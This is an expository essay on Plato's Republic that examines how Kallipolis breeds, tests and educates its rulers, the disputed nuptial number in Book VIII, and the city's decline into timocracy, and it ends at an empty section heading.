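# The decay of Plato's ideal city: failed succession and the decline of regimes

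## How Plato's city is meant to replace its rulers

The *Republic* is a philosophical dialogue that Plato wrote in Athens around 375 BC. Most of it is a conversation between his teacher Socrates and two younger men, Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus. The brothers want to know whether a just life is always better than an unjust one. To answer them, Socrates designs a good city in words and looks for justice there first. The city is called Kallipolis, "beautiful city", and philosophers rule it. In Books VIII and IX, Socrates describes how even this city would fall, beginning with rulers who fail to produce successors as good as themselves. This decline is hard to understand without knowing the elaborate procedure for replacing rulers that he sets out in the earlier books.

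Scholars cite the text by the page numbers of a sixteenth-century edition, a system Lalor, in *Plato's Republic*, describes as still standard. In 546b, for example, the number gives the page and the letter a portion of it, so the same reference works in any translation, including Paul Shorey's version of Plato's *Republic* (1930). The ten "books" are a less precise way to locate a passage. Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator whose version Project Gutenberg reissued as Plato's *The Republic* (1998), thought this division was probably made after Plato's time.

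### The city and the soul

Kallipolis has three classes. Farmers, craftsmen and traders supply what everyone needs. Soldiers, whom Socrates calls auxiliaries, defend the city and carry out the rulers' decisions. The rulers come from the best of the soldiers, and the term "guardians" covers both soldiers and rulers. Each person does the one job that suits his or her nature. Socrates defines justice in a city as each class doing its own work and not interfering with the work of the others.

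Plato finds the same arrangement inside a person. The soul has a reasoning part, an appetite for food, drink, sex and the money that buys them, and a part called spirit, which gets angry and cares about honour. Eric Brown explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* that the argument for this division rests on the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, towards the same object, at the same time (436b). A man who craves a drink while judging that he had better not have it must therefore have at least two parts, appetite and reason. Spirit is what made Leontius furious with himself for wanting to stare at some corpses. A person is just when reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite accepts the arrangement.

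This matching of city and person is the city–soul analogy, and commentators disagree about how much it can support. Brown points out that Socrates sometimes treats the city merely as a place to look for ideas about the soul. At other times he argues that justice must be the same thing wherever it occurs, or that a whole city gets its qualities from its parts. The main ethical argument needs only the modest version of the analogy, but the story of decline needs a stronger one. In Book VIII Socrates asks whether constitutions spring "from the proverbial oak or rock" or from the characters of the citizens, which tip the scales and draw everything else after them (544d–e). Glaucon agrees that they can come only from character. If that is right, a constitution lasts as long as the city keeps producing people of the right kind, and good laws will not save it once the city stops producing them.

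### Arranged births

The procedure for replacing rulers begins before birth. Glaucon keeps hunting dogs and pedigree cocks, and Socrates gets him to admit that he breeds from the best of them, in their prime, and would expect the stock to degenerate otherwise. Glaucon agrees that the same applies to human beings. Socrates then concludes bluntly that the best men must sleep with the best women as often as possible and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible, and that the city must rear only the children of the best (459d–460b).

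The rulers arrange marriages at festivals with sacrifices and specially written hymns. They decide how many marriages to allow, so that the population stays level after losses from war and disease. They also rig a lottery for partners, so that an inferior man who does badly in it will "blame chance and not the rulers". Young men who distinguish themselves in war get more frequent access to women as a prize, which also gives the rulers a pretext for having them father as many children as possible. Only the rulers may know about these arrangements, because the guardians would quarrel if they found out.

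Officials take the babies of good parents to a common nursery and do everything they can to stop a mother from recognising her own. They "dispose of in secret" the children of inferior parents and any baby with a defect. Shorey notes that scholars disagree over whether the phrase is a euphemism for leaving infants to die.

Socrates also sets age limits for parents (460e). A woman bears children for the city from twenty to forty. A man begets them from the time he passes his peak as a runner until he is fifty-five. Socrates says a man's prime lasts thirty years, so he would start at about twenty-five. A child conceived outside these ages, or without the rulers' pairing, is born without the public prayers that good parents may have still better children (461a).

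### Sorting the children

Breeding only improves the odds, and Socrates expects exceptions. He deals with them through the myth of the metals, the second half of the "noble lie" that he wants the whole city to believe, including its rulers if possible. In the first half, the citizens take shape under the ground, so the land is their mother and they are all brothers. In the second, a god mixes gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen (415a).

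Children usually take after their parents, but a golden father may have a silver son, or a silver father a golden one, and so on through all the metals. So the god's first command to the rulers is to watch the mixture of metals in their children's souls more carefully than anything else. If a ruler's own son has bronze or iron in him, the rulers must put pity aside and send him down to the farmers or craftsmen. If a farmer's son has gold or silver, they must promote him. The command is backed by an oracle that the city will fall when a man of iron or bronze becomes its guardian (415c).

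Glaucon doubts that the first citizens would believe any of this, but he thinks their sons and later generations might. One generation therefore has to teach the next the fiction that supports the sorting.

When the rule returns in Book IV (423c–d), Socrates calls it easy, though Shorey reads the word as ironic. Aristotle objected in the *Politics* that moving people between classes would cause trouble. Shorey answers that Plato is stating the postulates of an ideal state, which is a fair defence of the design but does not remove a practical difficulty. A soul's metal is invisible, so the rulers have to infer it from years of conduct. The common nursery may help them to be impartial, since a ruler who does not know his own son has less reason to spare him. But impartiality does not help them tell gold from bronze, so they also have to pass on the ability to judge children to their successors.

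### Education and the tests of character

All future guardians are educated in gymnastics and in "music", which for the Greeks included poetry and stories as well as song. Socrates says that both, even gymnastics, are chiefly for the soul (410c). A man who only trains becomes hard and savage, loses whatever love of learning he had, and gets his way by violence. Listening only to sweet tunes softens a man, as fire softens iron, until he has no fight left in him. Guardians need to be gentle with their own people and brave against enemies, so the city will need a permanent overseer who can get the mixture right if its constitution is to survive (412a).

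Brown stresses how much Socrates expects of early training, which should lead a child to love fine things and hate shameful ones while still too young to understand why (401e–402a). For the same reason, Socrates is nervous about new styles of music. He thinks lawlessness enters through music unnoticed, because people take it for play, then spreads into character and business dealings and finally overturns the laws (424b–d). He sees no point in legislating for manners or contracts, since properly educated people will work out such rules for themselves.

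The guardians are then tested to find out which of them should rule. Rulers must be older than those they rule, and they must be the guardians who have held most firmly, all their lives, to the conviction that they should do what is best for the city (412b–414a). To work out how to identify them, Socrates asks how people lose their convictions. People give up a false belief willingly when they learn better, but they lose a true one against their will. This can happen by "theft", when argument or time removes the belief without their noticing, by force, when pain or grief changes their minds, or by "sorcery", when pleasure or fear does.

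The candidates face a separate trial for each danger. From childhood they are given tasks in which it would be easy to forget the principle or be talked out of it. They also undergo hard labour, pain and competition. Their elders lead them into frightening situations and then into pleasures, much as trainers take colts towards noise to see whether they shy. The elders test them "much more carefully than men do gold in the fire". Anyone who comes through unspoiled as a boy, a youth and a man becomes a ruler, and no one else does.

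These trials test steadfastness. A guardian who held to a mistaken idea of the city's good through every temptation would pass them all, but to rule well he also has to know what the good is.

### The long road to fifty

Book VII describes how future rulers gain knowledge and corrects the earlier selection, which picked old men. Heavy study belongs to the young, so the higher course has to start in childhood (536c–d). Children learn arithmetic, geometry and the other preliminary subjects as play. Socrates says that nothing learned under compulsion stays in the mind, and that play shows more clearly what each child is good at. The children also ride out to watch battles. For two or three years before the age of twenty, physical training leaves them too tired for anything else.

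The rulers make a first selection from candidates aged twenty. Those who pass spend ten years drawing together the sciences they learned piecemeal, until they can see how the subjects connect with one another and with the nature of things. This work is also the main test of a talent for dialectic, the method of question and answer by which a philosopher arrives at an account of what each thing really is. The rulers select again when the candidates are thirty, and those chosen study only dialectic for five years.

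Socrates delays the guardians' study of philosophy because young people who discover argument treat it as a sport. They refute others, are refuted in turn, and soon believe nothing they grew up with. He compares such a person to an adopted child who learns that his parents are not his own, cannot find the real ones, and drifts into the company of flatterers (537e–539c). Guardians who studied philosophy too early would lose the convictions that the earlier tests protect.

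At thirty-five the remaining candidates go back "down into the cave", Plato's image for the ordinary world of half-truths. They spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices, where they are tested to see whether they stay firm. At fifty, those who have proved best in everything come to see the good itself and use it as a pattern for ordering the city, its citizens and themselves. From then on they spend most of their time on philosophy and take turns at ruling, which they regard as a necessity rather than a great honour. Women with the right abilities follow the same course.

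The rulers also have a duty to educate their successors. Plato says at 540b that they depart for the Islands of the Blest only "when each generation has educated others like themselves to take their place". Shorey remarks that this sets the guardians apart from the statesmen of Athens, who in Plato's other dialogues cannot train their own successors.

The timetables for breeding and for selecting rulers do not fit together very well, though Socrates does not say so. Women stop bearing children at forty, ten years before the final selection, and men can father children for only five years after it. The rulers must therefore choose most parents by their results in the early trials, before the testing is finished.

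Throughout their careers, guardians also may not own land, houses or money, and they must hold their families in common. Later rulers will break both rules.

### Why Plato goes on to describe the city's fall

In Book IV, Socrates says that a state that starts well "proceeds as it were in a cycle of growth" (424a). Good education produces good natures, and people with good natures who receive the same education turn out better than their predecessors, both in general and as parents. On this account, Kallipolis should improve with every generation. Book VIII seems to contradict this, because Socrates says there that everything that comes into being must perish, including this city (546a).

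The two passages are closer than they look. The city's growth depends on keeping up its education, and Socrates goes on to warn the overseers against corruption that nobody notices. If better parents and better schooling improve each other, the process could presumably also run in reverse. A generation slightly worse by birth would teach slightly worse, and its pupils would have less to pass on. Book IV does not explain how the first bad generation could arise under rulers who know what they are doing, so that explanation is left to Book VIII.

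Plato describes the city's decline to help answer the original question about the just life. Glaucon and Adeimantus asked for proof that a just person whom everyone despises still lives better than an unjust one whom everyone admires. Socrates was about to survey the bad kinds of city and soul at the end of Book IV when his friends interrupted him, and Books V to VII deal with their objections. When he resumes, he states that the survey is meant to find the most unjust man, compare him with the most just, and see which is happier (545a). McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, warns that readers easily forget this purpose because the city takes up so much room, while Plato cares most about justice in a person.

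There are five regimes in the survey, each with a type of soul to match. From best to worst, they are:

1. aristocracy, literally rule by the best, which here means Kallipolis under its philosophers;
2. timocracy, rule by soldiers who love honour and victory;
3. oligarchy, rule by those who own enough property to qualify;
4. democracy, rule by the poor majority, with freedom as its highest aim;
5. tyranny, the lawless rule of one man for the sake of his own desires.

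The verdict on happiness depends mostly on the two ends of the list, the philosopher and the tyrant. Brown observes that Socrates goes almost directly to the contrast between them, rather than eliminating the unjust lives one at a time as a reader might expect. The steps in between explain how a city moves from rule by philosophers to tyranny. McAleer finds that these steps all involve changes to the education that Socrates prescribed for the guardians in Books II and III.

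## The marriage number and why wise rulers get it wrong

Socrates says that change in any constitution begins when members of the ruling class fall out, and that nobody can overturn a ruling class that stays united, however small it is (545d). This makes the fall of Kallipolis hard to explain, because its rulers seem to have little reason to fall out. They own nothing worth quarrelling over, do not know which children are their own, and have spent most of their lives passing tests of loyalty to the city.

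Socrates has the Muses answer. He suggests calling on them, as Homer does, to tell "how faction first fell upon them", and he imagines them speaking in the grand manner of tragedy while teasing him and Glaucon like children. The Muses trace the whole decline to badly timed marriages. They describe the right time with a number so obscure that scholars still disagree about its value.

### The Muses' speech

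The Muses grant that a city built like this one is hard to shake, but say it must perish because everything that comes into being does. Nobody could work out from that general law when or how the city will end. Marongiu (2022), in *Plato’s ‘nuptial’ number and the decline of Kallipolis*, separates the law from the more specific explanation that follows, which concerns fertility. Plants and animals have fertile and barren periods, in soul as well as in body, and these recur in cycles that are short for short-lived creatures and long for long-lived ones.

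Humans also have such a cycle, and the rulers must find it by "calculation together with sense perception". Although they are wise, they will at some point miss it and have children at the wrong time.

The Muses then distinguish divine births from human ones. A perfect number contains the period of a "divine" creature, which Plutarch, in *De animae procreatione in Timaeo*, took to be the world itself. A different, "geometrical" number governs whether human births are better or worse. When the guardians get this number wrong and bring brides and bridegrooms together out of season, the children will be neither gifted nor fortunate. The older generation still puts the best of these children into office, but even they are unworthy of it, and the decline starts with them.

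The rulers get a date wrong, although they have had the full education and want good successors as much as they ever did. Nobody in the city has yet become greedy or ambitious.

### Working out the number

The Muses describe how to construct the number in one long sentence, the second half of which is definite enough to work out on paper. The numbers four and three, "married with five", yield two "harmonies" when "thrice increased". One is a square, "so many times a hundred". The other is an oblong made from a hundred cubes of three and a hundred squares of the "rational diagonal" of five, each square less one (or of the "irrational" diagonal, each less two).

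Three, four and five are the sides of the smallest right-angled triangle with whole-number sides, since 9 + 16 = 25. The oblong is the easier harmony to start with, because the main interpretations agree about its ingredients. The "diagonal of five" is the diagonal of a square whose sides are 5 long. By Pythagoras' theorem the square of this diagonal is 25 + 25 = 50, so the diagonal itself is √50, or about 7.07. No fraction expresses √50 exactly, which is why Plato calls it irrational. The "rational" diagonal is the nearest whole number, 7. Both versions of the instruction now lead to the same place:

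- 7² − 1 = 49 − 1 = 48
- (√50)² − 2 = 50 − 2 = 48

A hundred of these make 4,800. The cube of 3 is 27, and a hundred of those make 2,700.

The 7 comes from a known procedure for producing sides and diagonals in pairs, which Proclus, a Neoplatonist philosopher of the fifth century AD, explains in his eighty pages on this speech. The first side and diagonal are both 1. Each new side is the sum of the previous side and diagonal, and each new diagonal is the previous diagonal plus twice the previous side. The next pairs are therefore 2 and 3, then 5 and 7. In every pair, the square of the diagonal differs by exactly 1 from twice the square of the side (1 and 2, 9 and 8, 49 and 50). The pairs get closer to the true ratio of a square's diagonal to its side but never reach it. Plato does not compare this to the rulers, who also come close and miss, though a reader might see a hint of it here.

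Most modern interpreters take 4,800 and 2,700 to be the two sides of the oblong and multiply them:

4,800 × 2,700 = 12,960,000 = 3,600²

This result is attractive because 12,960,000 is also a perfect square, with a side of 3,600, or 36 times a hundred. The same number can therefore represent both harmonies, one as a square and the other as an oblong.

Two nineteenth-century scholars proposed different ways to get from three, four and five to 3,600. James Adam, an editor of the *Republic*, multiplied the three numbers to get 60. He took "thrice increased" to mean multiplying by 60 three more times, which gives 60⁴, or 12,960,000. Friedrich Hultsch added the numbers to get 12, multiplied by three to get 36, and took "so many times a hundred" to turn 36 into 3,600, the side of the square.

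Thomas Heath, in his history of Greek mathematics, *From Thales to Euclid*, preferred Hultsch's route. He thought that "thrice increased" could hardly mean raising 60 to the fourth power. Adam's route also reaches 3,600² before the words "so many times a hundred", which makes those words redundant. Adam had objected that the Greek for "multiplied by three" would need a different construction, but Heath thought a mathematician could naturally phrase it as Plato did. The shared total lends little support to either of these incompatible routes, because the oblong had already supplied it and any route from three, four and five had to arrive there.

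Adam also found a smaller number in the first half of the sentence, where the Muses speak of "root and square increases" with "three intervals and four terms". He took these increases to be cubes and added the cubes of the triangle's sides to get 27 + 64 + 125 = 216, which is the cube of 6. Friedrich Schleiermacher, the German translator of Plato, had already settled on 216, calculated as 8 × 27, or its square. According to Allen's *Nuptial Arithmetic* (1994), the passage had held up Schleiermacher's translation for twelve years. In 1918 A. G. Laird argued that there is no second number. He read the first half of the sentence as a general method of building proportions, which the second half applies to three, four and five.

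### Ten thousand days and seven and a half thousand

A rival calculation uses a method of that kind and gets much smaller numbers. Marongiu sets it out step by step, drawing on Proclus and referring to a 2003 article by Kathleen McNamee and Michael Jacovides. Here "thrice increased" means carried up to the third dimension, from lengths to solids. Three and four then produce four solid numbers:

- 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
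- 3 × 3 × 4 = 36
- 3 × 4 × 4 = 48
- 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

In the series 27, 36, 48, 64, each number is to the next as 3 is to 4, so the series is a proportion with four terms and three intervals, as the first half of the sentence requires. The "like" numbers are the cubes, 27 and 64, and the "unlike" ones are 36 and 48, whose factors are not all equal.

Adding alternate terms gives 36 + 64 = 100 and 27 + 48 = 75. Multiplying each sum by 100 gives 10,000, a square of 100 by 100, and 7,500, an oblong of 100 by 75. The oblong is the sum of the same two numbers as before, 4,800 and 2,700.

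So the dispute is over whether to multiply 4,800 by 2,700 or add them. English translations often call the two numbers the "sides" of the oblong, which would mean multiplying them, but the Greek has no word for "side" here and only lists the two quantities. Adding also fits Plato's description of the oblong as "of equal length one way". The sum, 7,500, is the area of a rectangle of 100 by 75, which shares a side with a square of 100 by 100. A rectangle of 4,800 by 2,700 shares no side with a square of 3,600 by 3,600.

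If the two harmonies are numbers of days, they fit the age limits for parents in Book V surprisingly well. In Marongiu's table of the cycles, which she credits to Konrad Gaiser, the second cycle falls close to the years in which Socrates wants each sex to have children.

| | Length of one cycle | Second cycle, by age | Age limits in Book V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 days, about 27.5 years | 27.5 to 55 | about 25 to 55 |
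| Women | 7,500 days, about 20.5 years | 20.5 to 41 | 20 to 40 |

At least one ancient reader also counted in days. McNamee (2001), in *A Plato Papyrus with Shorthand Marginalia*, deciphered the marginal notes on a papyrus of Book VIII from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt, which its first editors dated to the late second century AD. The annotator mixed ordinary Greek with shorthand and signs from account books, and McNamee thinks he may have been a private tutor who also did some clerical work. One of his notes gives 7,500 days, or twenty years, for the "female" number. He wrote more than five hundred years after Plato, so the note doesn't prove what Plato meant, but it shows that the interpretation is ancient.

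This reading makes the number too easy. Socrates states the age limits openly in Book V, and anyone with a calendar could enforce them. If the number contained nothing more, wise rulers could get it wrong only through carelessness. A defender could answer that the cycles only set limits, and that the rulers still have to judge the best moment within them for a particular couple. That may be right, but then the number leaves out most of what the rulers need to know.

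The larger value has the opposite fault. Counted in days, 12,960,000 comes to 36,000 years of 360 days each. ProofWiki's *12,960,000/Historical Note* identifies this with the "great year", but notes that there is no sign Plato ever mentioned it. A great year is the time the planets and stars take to return together to their starting positions, and ancient estimates varied widely. The Oxyrhynchus annotator cites 10,800 years from Heraclitus, and Allen reports 15,000 from Macrobius as well as the 36,000 of a later astronomical tradition. The Muses, however, assign the cosmic period to the divine creature and the geometrical number to human beings. It is also hard to see how a period of 36,000 years would help anyone decide in which year to hold a marriage festival.

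### Is there a value to find?

Cicero was already using Plato's number as a byword for obscurity in the first century BC. Theon of Smyrna, who wrote a handbook on the mathematics needed for reading Plato, left it out as inexplicable. In the nineteenth century Victor Cousin declined to translate the sentence into French, and Francis Cornford dropped it from his English version of 1941. Those who attempted a solution proposed 1,728, 5,040, 8,128, 17,500 and 760,000, among others. Allen describes the agreement on 12,960,000 as shaky.

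Ehrhardt (1986), in *The word of the Muses (Plato, Rep. 8.546)*, thought it a mistake to search the passage for a hidden cosmic number. Proclus, as a Neoplatonist, naturally expected ancient books to contain secrets, but Ehrhardt thought modern scholars who look for such a number were treating Plato as a "mystery-monger". Ehrhardt also complained that they decide on the answer before they read the text. One of them had announced that the number could be known in advance to be a multiple of 190,000. Ehrhardt further objected that the usual interpretation takes the passage out of context, as if it belonged to the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the making of the universe.

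The complaint about ready-made answers is strong, given how Adam and Hultsch reached the same total, but calling the sentence nonsense goes too far. Even Cousin, who refused to translate it, argued that a sentence written by Plato and discussed by Aristotle must be intelligible. Aristotle quotes the words about four, three and five without any sign of puzzlement, and the two routes to 48 agree too neatly to be an accident. Plato plainly had a calculation in mind, but he left out the unit and the starting date, and without those no value would enable a ruler to fix the day of a wedding. The argument about succession therefore depends on why the rulers fail, not on which value is correct.

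### Why wise rulers miss it

Proclus blamed the rulers' error on their senses. As Marongiu quotes him, the rulers use reasoning together with perception, and perception lacks the infallibility of pure thought. The city falls because they have to take their starting figures from what they see, through what Proclus calls "dull organs", and not because of their calculations. This explanation suits Plato's general view of knowledge, and it protects the philosophers' reputation by leaving their wisdom intact.

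Plato's own work contains evidence against it, which Marongiu prints beside Proclus. In the *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates considers the idea that false judgement always comes from matching thoughts to perceptions wrongly. He gives it up because people also make mistakes about numbers alone. Some think that five and seven make eleven, and people go wrong more often with larger numbers. A ruler with perfect observations could still make a mistake in a long calculation. The guardians' years of mathematics should make such mistakes rare, but the Muses mention both calculation and perception, and nothing they say rules out errors in calculation.

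A deeper explanation is that the rulers are trying to know something that changes. In the *Timaeus* Plato divides what always is, which reason can grasp, from what comes to be and passes away, which is only a matter for opinion and "unreasoning sense perception". Births belong to the second group. In Book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates applies the same thought to the sky, saying that a true astronomer would think it absurd to expect visible bodies to keep the ratios of day to month and month to year without ever deviating (530b). If that is so, a ruler could have the right number of days and still get the wrong moment, because the days are not quite regular.

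If the rulers' perception is at fault, better observation should reduce the errors, perhaps greatly if the city is patient. If the fertile period itself is irregular, some errors will remain however careful the rulers are. The Muses' remark that everything which comes into being must perish favours the second explanation. On either explanation, the education that Socrates gives his rulers does not prepare them for this task, because a philosopher who has seen the good knows what a well-ordered city is like but not when two people should marry.

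Plato took a different approach to this difficulty in the *Laws*, his last and longest dialogue. The speaker there asks bride and groom to stay sober at their wedding (775b–c). It is practically impossible to tell on which night or day a child will be conceived, he reasons, so the couple should be in a fit state throughout. This rule works whenever conception happens, whereas the method used by the rulers of Kallipolis works only if they get the time right.

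According to an interpretation associated with Leo Strauss and his student Allan Bloom, Plato makes the arithmetic in the speech absurd on purpose, to show that no city can bring love under rational control. The best evidence for this reading comes from Book V, where Socrates says that young men and women who live and train together will be drawn to each other by necessity. Glaucon replies that the necessity is erotic, not geometrical, and that it has more power over most people (458d). Then in Book VIII the city collapses because its rulers tried to govern sex by a geometrical number.

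The tone supports them up to a point. Socrates says that the Muses are "playing with us", and at the end he says that what they tell us must be right, since they are Muses (547a). G. M. A. Grube, whose translation Marongiu adapts, warned readers on these grounds not to take the mathematical myth too literally. But the joke about desire does not quite match the failure Plato describes. The Muses say that the rulers themselves arrange the bad marriages because they do not know the right time. They do not say that lovers defy the rulers or that passion carries the rulers away. Socrates also treats the consequences seriously, since the rest of Book VIII follows from them. It seems best to take the playfulness as a warning against relying on the value of the number, and to take the rulers' ignorance literally.

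### Aristotle's objection

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, criticised Plato's passage in the *Politics* (1316a1–17). He did not dispute that nature sometimes produces people whom no education can make good, but he asked why this should cause change in the best city in particular. If everything decays in time, then bad births threaten every city, and everything else that comes into being, so Socrates has not given a cause specific to Kallipolis. Aristotle also asked whether something that came into being the day before a cycle ended would change at the same moment as things that are much older.

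Marsilio Ficino, the fifteenth-century Florentine who translated all of Plato into Latin, replied by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Allen compares them to endemic and epidemic disease, a comparison that came easily to Ficino, a physician's son. In Ficino's account, most cities fall through their own faults. A perfect city has none, so only a cause that affects everything under the heavens can bring it down, and Ficino found this cause in the order of the stars. He could therefore accept Aristotle's point that the cause is common to all things.

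Ficino answers the charge of irrelevance well, but only by making the fall a matter of fate. In the Muses' speech, the rulers make a mistake. Their ignorance would hardly be worth mentioning if the stars had settled everything.

Another reply keeps the mistake as the cause of the city's fall. Bad births may happen everywhere, but Kallipolis is unusually exposed to them. In an ordinary city, couples marry when they like, so good and bad births are scattered across the years, and the constitution does not rely on the children of any one class being exceptional. Kallipolis does rely on this, and its rulers hold the marriages together at festivals. One wrong date therefore spoils every child conceived at that festival, and a run of wrong dates could spoil a generation. Plato does not make this point, but it follows from the arrangements in Book V, and it gives Aristotle the special cause he asked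 for. It also answers his puzzle about timing, since the city's fall requires only that one group of future rulers be born badly together, not that old and new things all change on the same day.

### What a one per cent risk does over time

Some invented figures illustrate how much a rare mistake matters. Suppose that each generation of rulers has a 1% chance of making an irreparable error, however well earlier generations did. The probability that the city survives *n* generations is then 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% after ten generations, 50% after 69, and less than 1% after 459. If a generation lasts thirty years, the probability falls to 50% after a little more than two thousand years.

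Wiser rulers would only delay the city's fall. With a risk of 0.1% per generation, its chance of survival drops to half after about 693 generations. As long as the risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, that chance keeps falling towards zero. This is a fair arithmetical version of the Muses' claim that even such a city must perish.

Correcting blunders makes more difference than avoiding them. If rulers blunder in one generation out of ten but correct 99 of every 100 blunders, their risk of lasting damage is 0.1% per generation. Their city can expect to last about ten times as long as one whose rulers blunder once in a hundred generations and correct nothing. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, a city would need its risk to keep shrinking. If the risk began at 1% and halved with every generation, the city would have about a 98% chance of never falling. The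 "cycle of growth" in Book IV would have to work something like this.

Kallipolis can repair itself by testing the metals. If the rulers could recognise a badly born generation, they could pass it over and promote gifted children of farmers and craftsmen. The city therefore falls only if the testing fails as well as the timing, and by then the children of the mistimed marriages will be doing the testing.

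## From the rule of the wise to timocracy

The Muses' account of how mistimed marriages lead to a new regime (546d–547c) is only a few lines long but covers at least three generations. The first bad rulers have poor natures, their successors have a poor education as well, and the generation after that fights over property.

### From poor natures to poor judgement

The philosophers install the first bad rulers by putting the best of the badly born children into office. This is hard to reconcile with Book III, where only a candidate who came through every trial unspoiled could rule. Perhaps the trials still rank the candidates correctly, and the elders choose the best of a poor group because the city must have rulers. McAleer suggests instead that nobody notices the change, just as nobody notices lawlessness creeping in through music in Book IV. On either view, the elders could have looked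 for better candidates among the farmers and craftsmen, but the Muses mention no promotions.

In Plato's account the new rulers neglect music first and physical training later. He does not explain the order, but it is probably because people soon notice when soldiers are unfit, while young people who have heard too few good songs and stories may look no different for years. The philosophers gave these rulers the full education, so their neglect comes from their natures. As a result, the next generation gets a worse education, whatever its natural gifts.

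The rulers chosen from these pupils are poor at testing the metals in children's souls. This loss is decisive because the city relied on testing to recover from a bad generation. Rulers who cannot recognise a golden child choose successors who cannot do so either, and those successors choose the next testers. In *Injustice and instability in Plato’s Republic*, Fossati describes this as a reversal of Book IV's cycle of growth, with badly educated rulers letting more and more people with weak natures into the ruling group.

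If rulers still take office at fifty, at least a century passes between the first badly timed marriage festival and the quarrel it leads to. Everyone who arranged the marriages at that festival is dead by then. The children of the festival begin to rule fifty years after it, children born under them reach office about fifty years later, and the testing fails only at that point.

### Why testing matters more than breeding

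An example with invented numbers shows how much a city loses when it can no longer test who is fit to rule. Suppose fitness to rule is a single quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the general population. The guardians who become parents average +2, a score in about the top 2% of the population. Heritability is 0.5, which here means that children keep, on average, half of their parents' distance from the general average. The guardians' children therefore average +1, and their scores also have a standard deviation of 1. The city wants rulers who score above +2.

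If the scores follow the normal bell curve, about 16 of every 100 guardian children pass that mark. Only about 2.3% of other children do, but if there are 20 times as many of them, that is about 45 out of 2,000. So about three quarters of the 61 suitable children are born outside the guardian class.

Suppose a mistimed festival wipes out the guardians' advantage, so that their children average 0 like everyone else's. A city that recruits only from guardian families would then have 2 suitable candidates instead of 16, a loss of about 86%, while a city that recruits from every class would have 48 instead of 61, a loss of about 22%. Choosing better parents would help much less than searching more widely. Parents who averaged +2.5 would have children averaging +1.25, and about 23 in 100 would pass the mark instead of 16.

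Suitable children are hard to identify because they are so rare among the 2,000. A single trial that passed 90% of the suitable children and wrongly passed 5% of the others would promote about 41 suitable children and 98 unsuitable ones. Two independent trials of this quality would promote about 37 suitable children and only 5 unsuitable ones, which is a good argument for the long series of trials in Book III. But if careless testers wrongly passed 20% of the unsuitable children at each trial, about 78 of them would pass both, instead of 5.

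Plato's metals are kinds of soul, not points on a scale, and he gives no such figures. But he expects exceptions in every class, and if the farmers and craftsmen greatly outnumber the guardians, this is enough to make the ability to find the exceptions more valuable than the ability to breed.

### Division among the rulers

Once the testing fails, iron mixes with silver and bronze with gold. Fossati takes this to mean that the ruling group contains more and more people of iron and bronze and fewer of gold and silver. McAleer takes it to mean that the baser metals infect the rulers' own golden souls. The text gives both readings some support. Socrates describes two groups pulling against each other, but he also says that the clever men of the new regime are no longer simple characters but "of mixed strain" (547e). On either reading, the rulers now want different things. The iron and bronze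 natures want land, houses, gold and silver. The gold and silver natures already have riches in their souls, and they try to bring the others back to virtue and the old constitution.

This is the quarrel Socrates was looking for when he said that a constitution changes only if its ruling class divides (545d). He had already applied the idea to Kallipolis in Book V of the *Republic*, where he says that if the guardians never quarrel among themselves, the rest of the city is in no danger of dividing (465b). In the *Laws*, the main speaker suggests that only its own rulers have ever brought down a kingdom or any other government (683e).

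Shorey's notes to Plato add some modern support from the French writer Ludovic Halévy, who thought that for a century his country's governments had been overthrown only by themselves. Aristotle made a narrower claim in the *Politics*, that a united oligarchy is not easily destroyed from within (1306a). W. L. Newman, who edited the *Politics*, thought that Aristotle could not have accepted Plato's sweeping version.

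Aristotle's claim is safer, because a united ruling class can still lose a war. Plato's also risks becoming true by definition. Rulers who are losing power nearly always quarrel about what to do, and a historian can then call the quarrel the cause. For Kallipolis, however, Plato explains where the quarrel comes from. Earlier rulers let the wrong people into the ruling class, so its members have different natures and fall out.

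### A compromise at the farmers' expense

The two sides among the rulers compromise by agreeing to divide the land and houses among themselves as private property and to enslave the farmers and craftsmen, "their former friends and supporters" (547c). According to Fossati, the side driven by appetite gets the property and the subjects, while the side that still follows reason keeps the ruling class in charge of defence and war. This is a poor bargain for the better side, since much of that military work is now keeping watch over the people whose freedom the guardians used to protect.

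Menn (2006), in *On Plato's Πολιτεία*, treats this division of the land as the founding act of timocracy. The new landowners supervise estates instead of ploughing their own fields, and they try to get more produce out of the workers than the workers need to live on. Their interests therefore conflict with the workers' and often with the city's. Socrates had warned at the end of Book III that guardians who acquired land, houses and money would become hostile masters of the other citizens. They would spend their lives plotting and being plotted against, and would fear enemies inside the city more than enemies outside it (417a–b).

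The settlement also makes the original mistake much harder to correct, though Plato does not draw this conclusion. In the invented example, three quarters of the suitable children come from outside the guardian class. Their families are now serfs, and rulers who fear their serfs are unlikely to promote a serf's gifted son. With private households restored, a ruler also knows which boy is his own and has an estate to leave him.

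### Life in a timocracy

Socrates knows no name for this regime, so he coins "timocracy", or "timarchy", from the Greek word for honour. He places it halfway between Kallipolis and oligarchy. Its citizens still respect their rulers, and its soldiers still eat together, train hard and stay out of farming, crafts and trade.

The timocratic city is afraid to put clever men in office, because the clever men it has are no longer straightforward, and it prefers spirited, simpler men who are better suited to war than to peace (547e). Men now claim office on the strength of what they have done in war or in preparing for it. The city's caution is reasonable, but it means that even competent selection produces soldiers instead of philosophers. The city admires the tricks and stratagems of war and spends most of its time fighting.

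Timocratic rulers love money, as oligarchs do, but have to hide it. They keep private treasuries at home, where they spend lavishly on women and anyone else they please. They are stingy with their own money, which they value but may not openly possess, and generous with other people's. Socrates says they run away from the law as boys run away from their father. He blames their education, which relied on force instead of persuasion and put gymnastics above music (548b–c).

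McAleer hesitates to call such people simply unjust, because a man who dreads shame will usually avoid what his society considers wrong. He also distinguishes being worthy of honour from being honoured, and thinks that people in a competitive culture easily slide from seeking the first to seeking the second. This would help to explain the hidden treasuries, since a man who cares mainly about being honoured has little reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

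### The Spartan model

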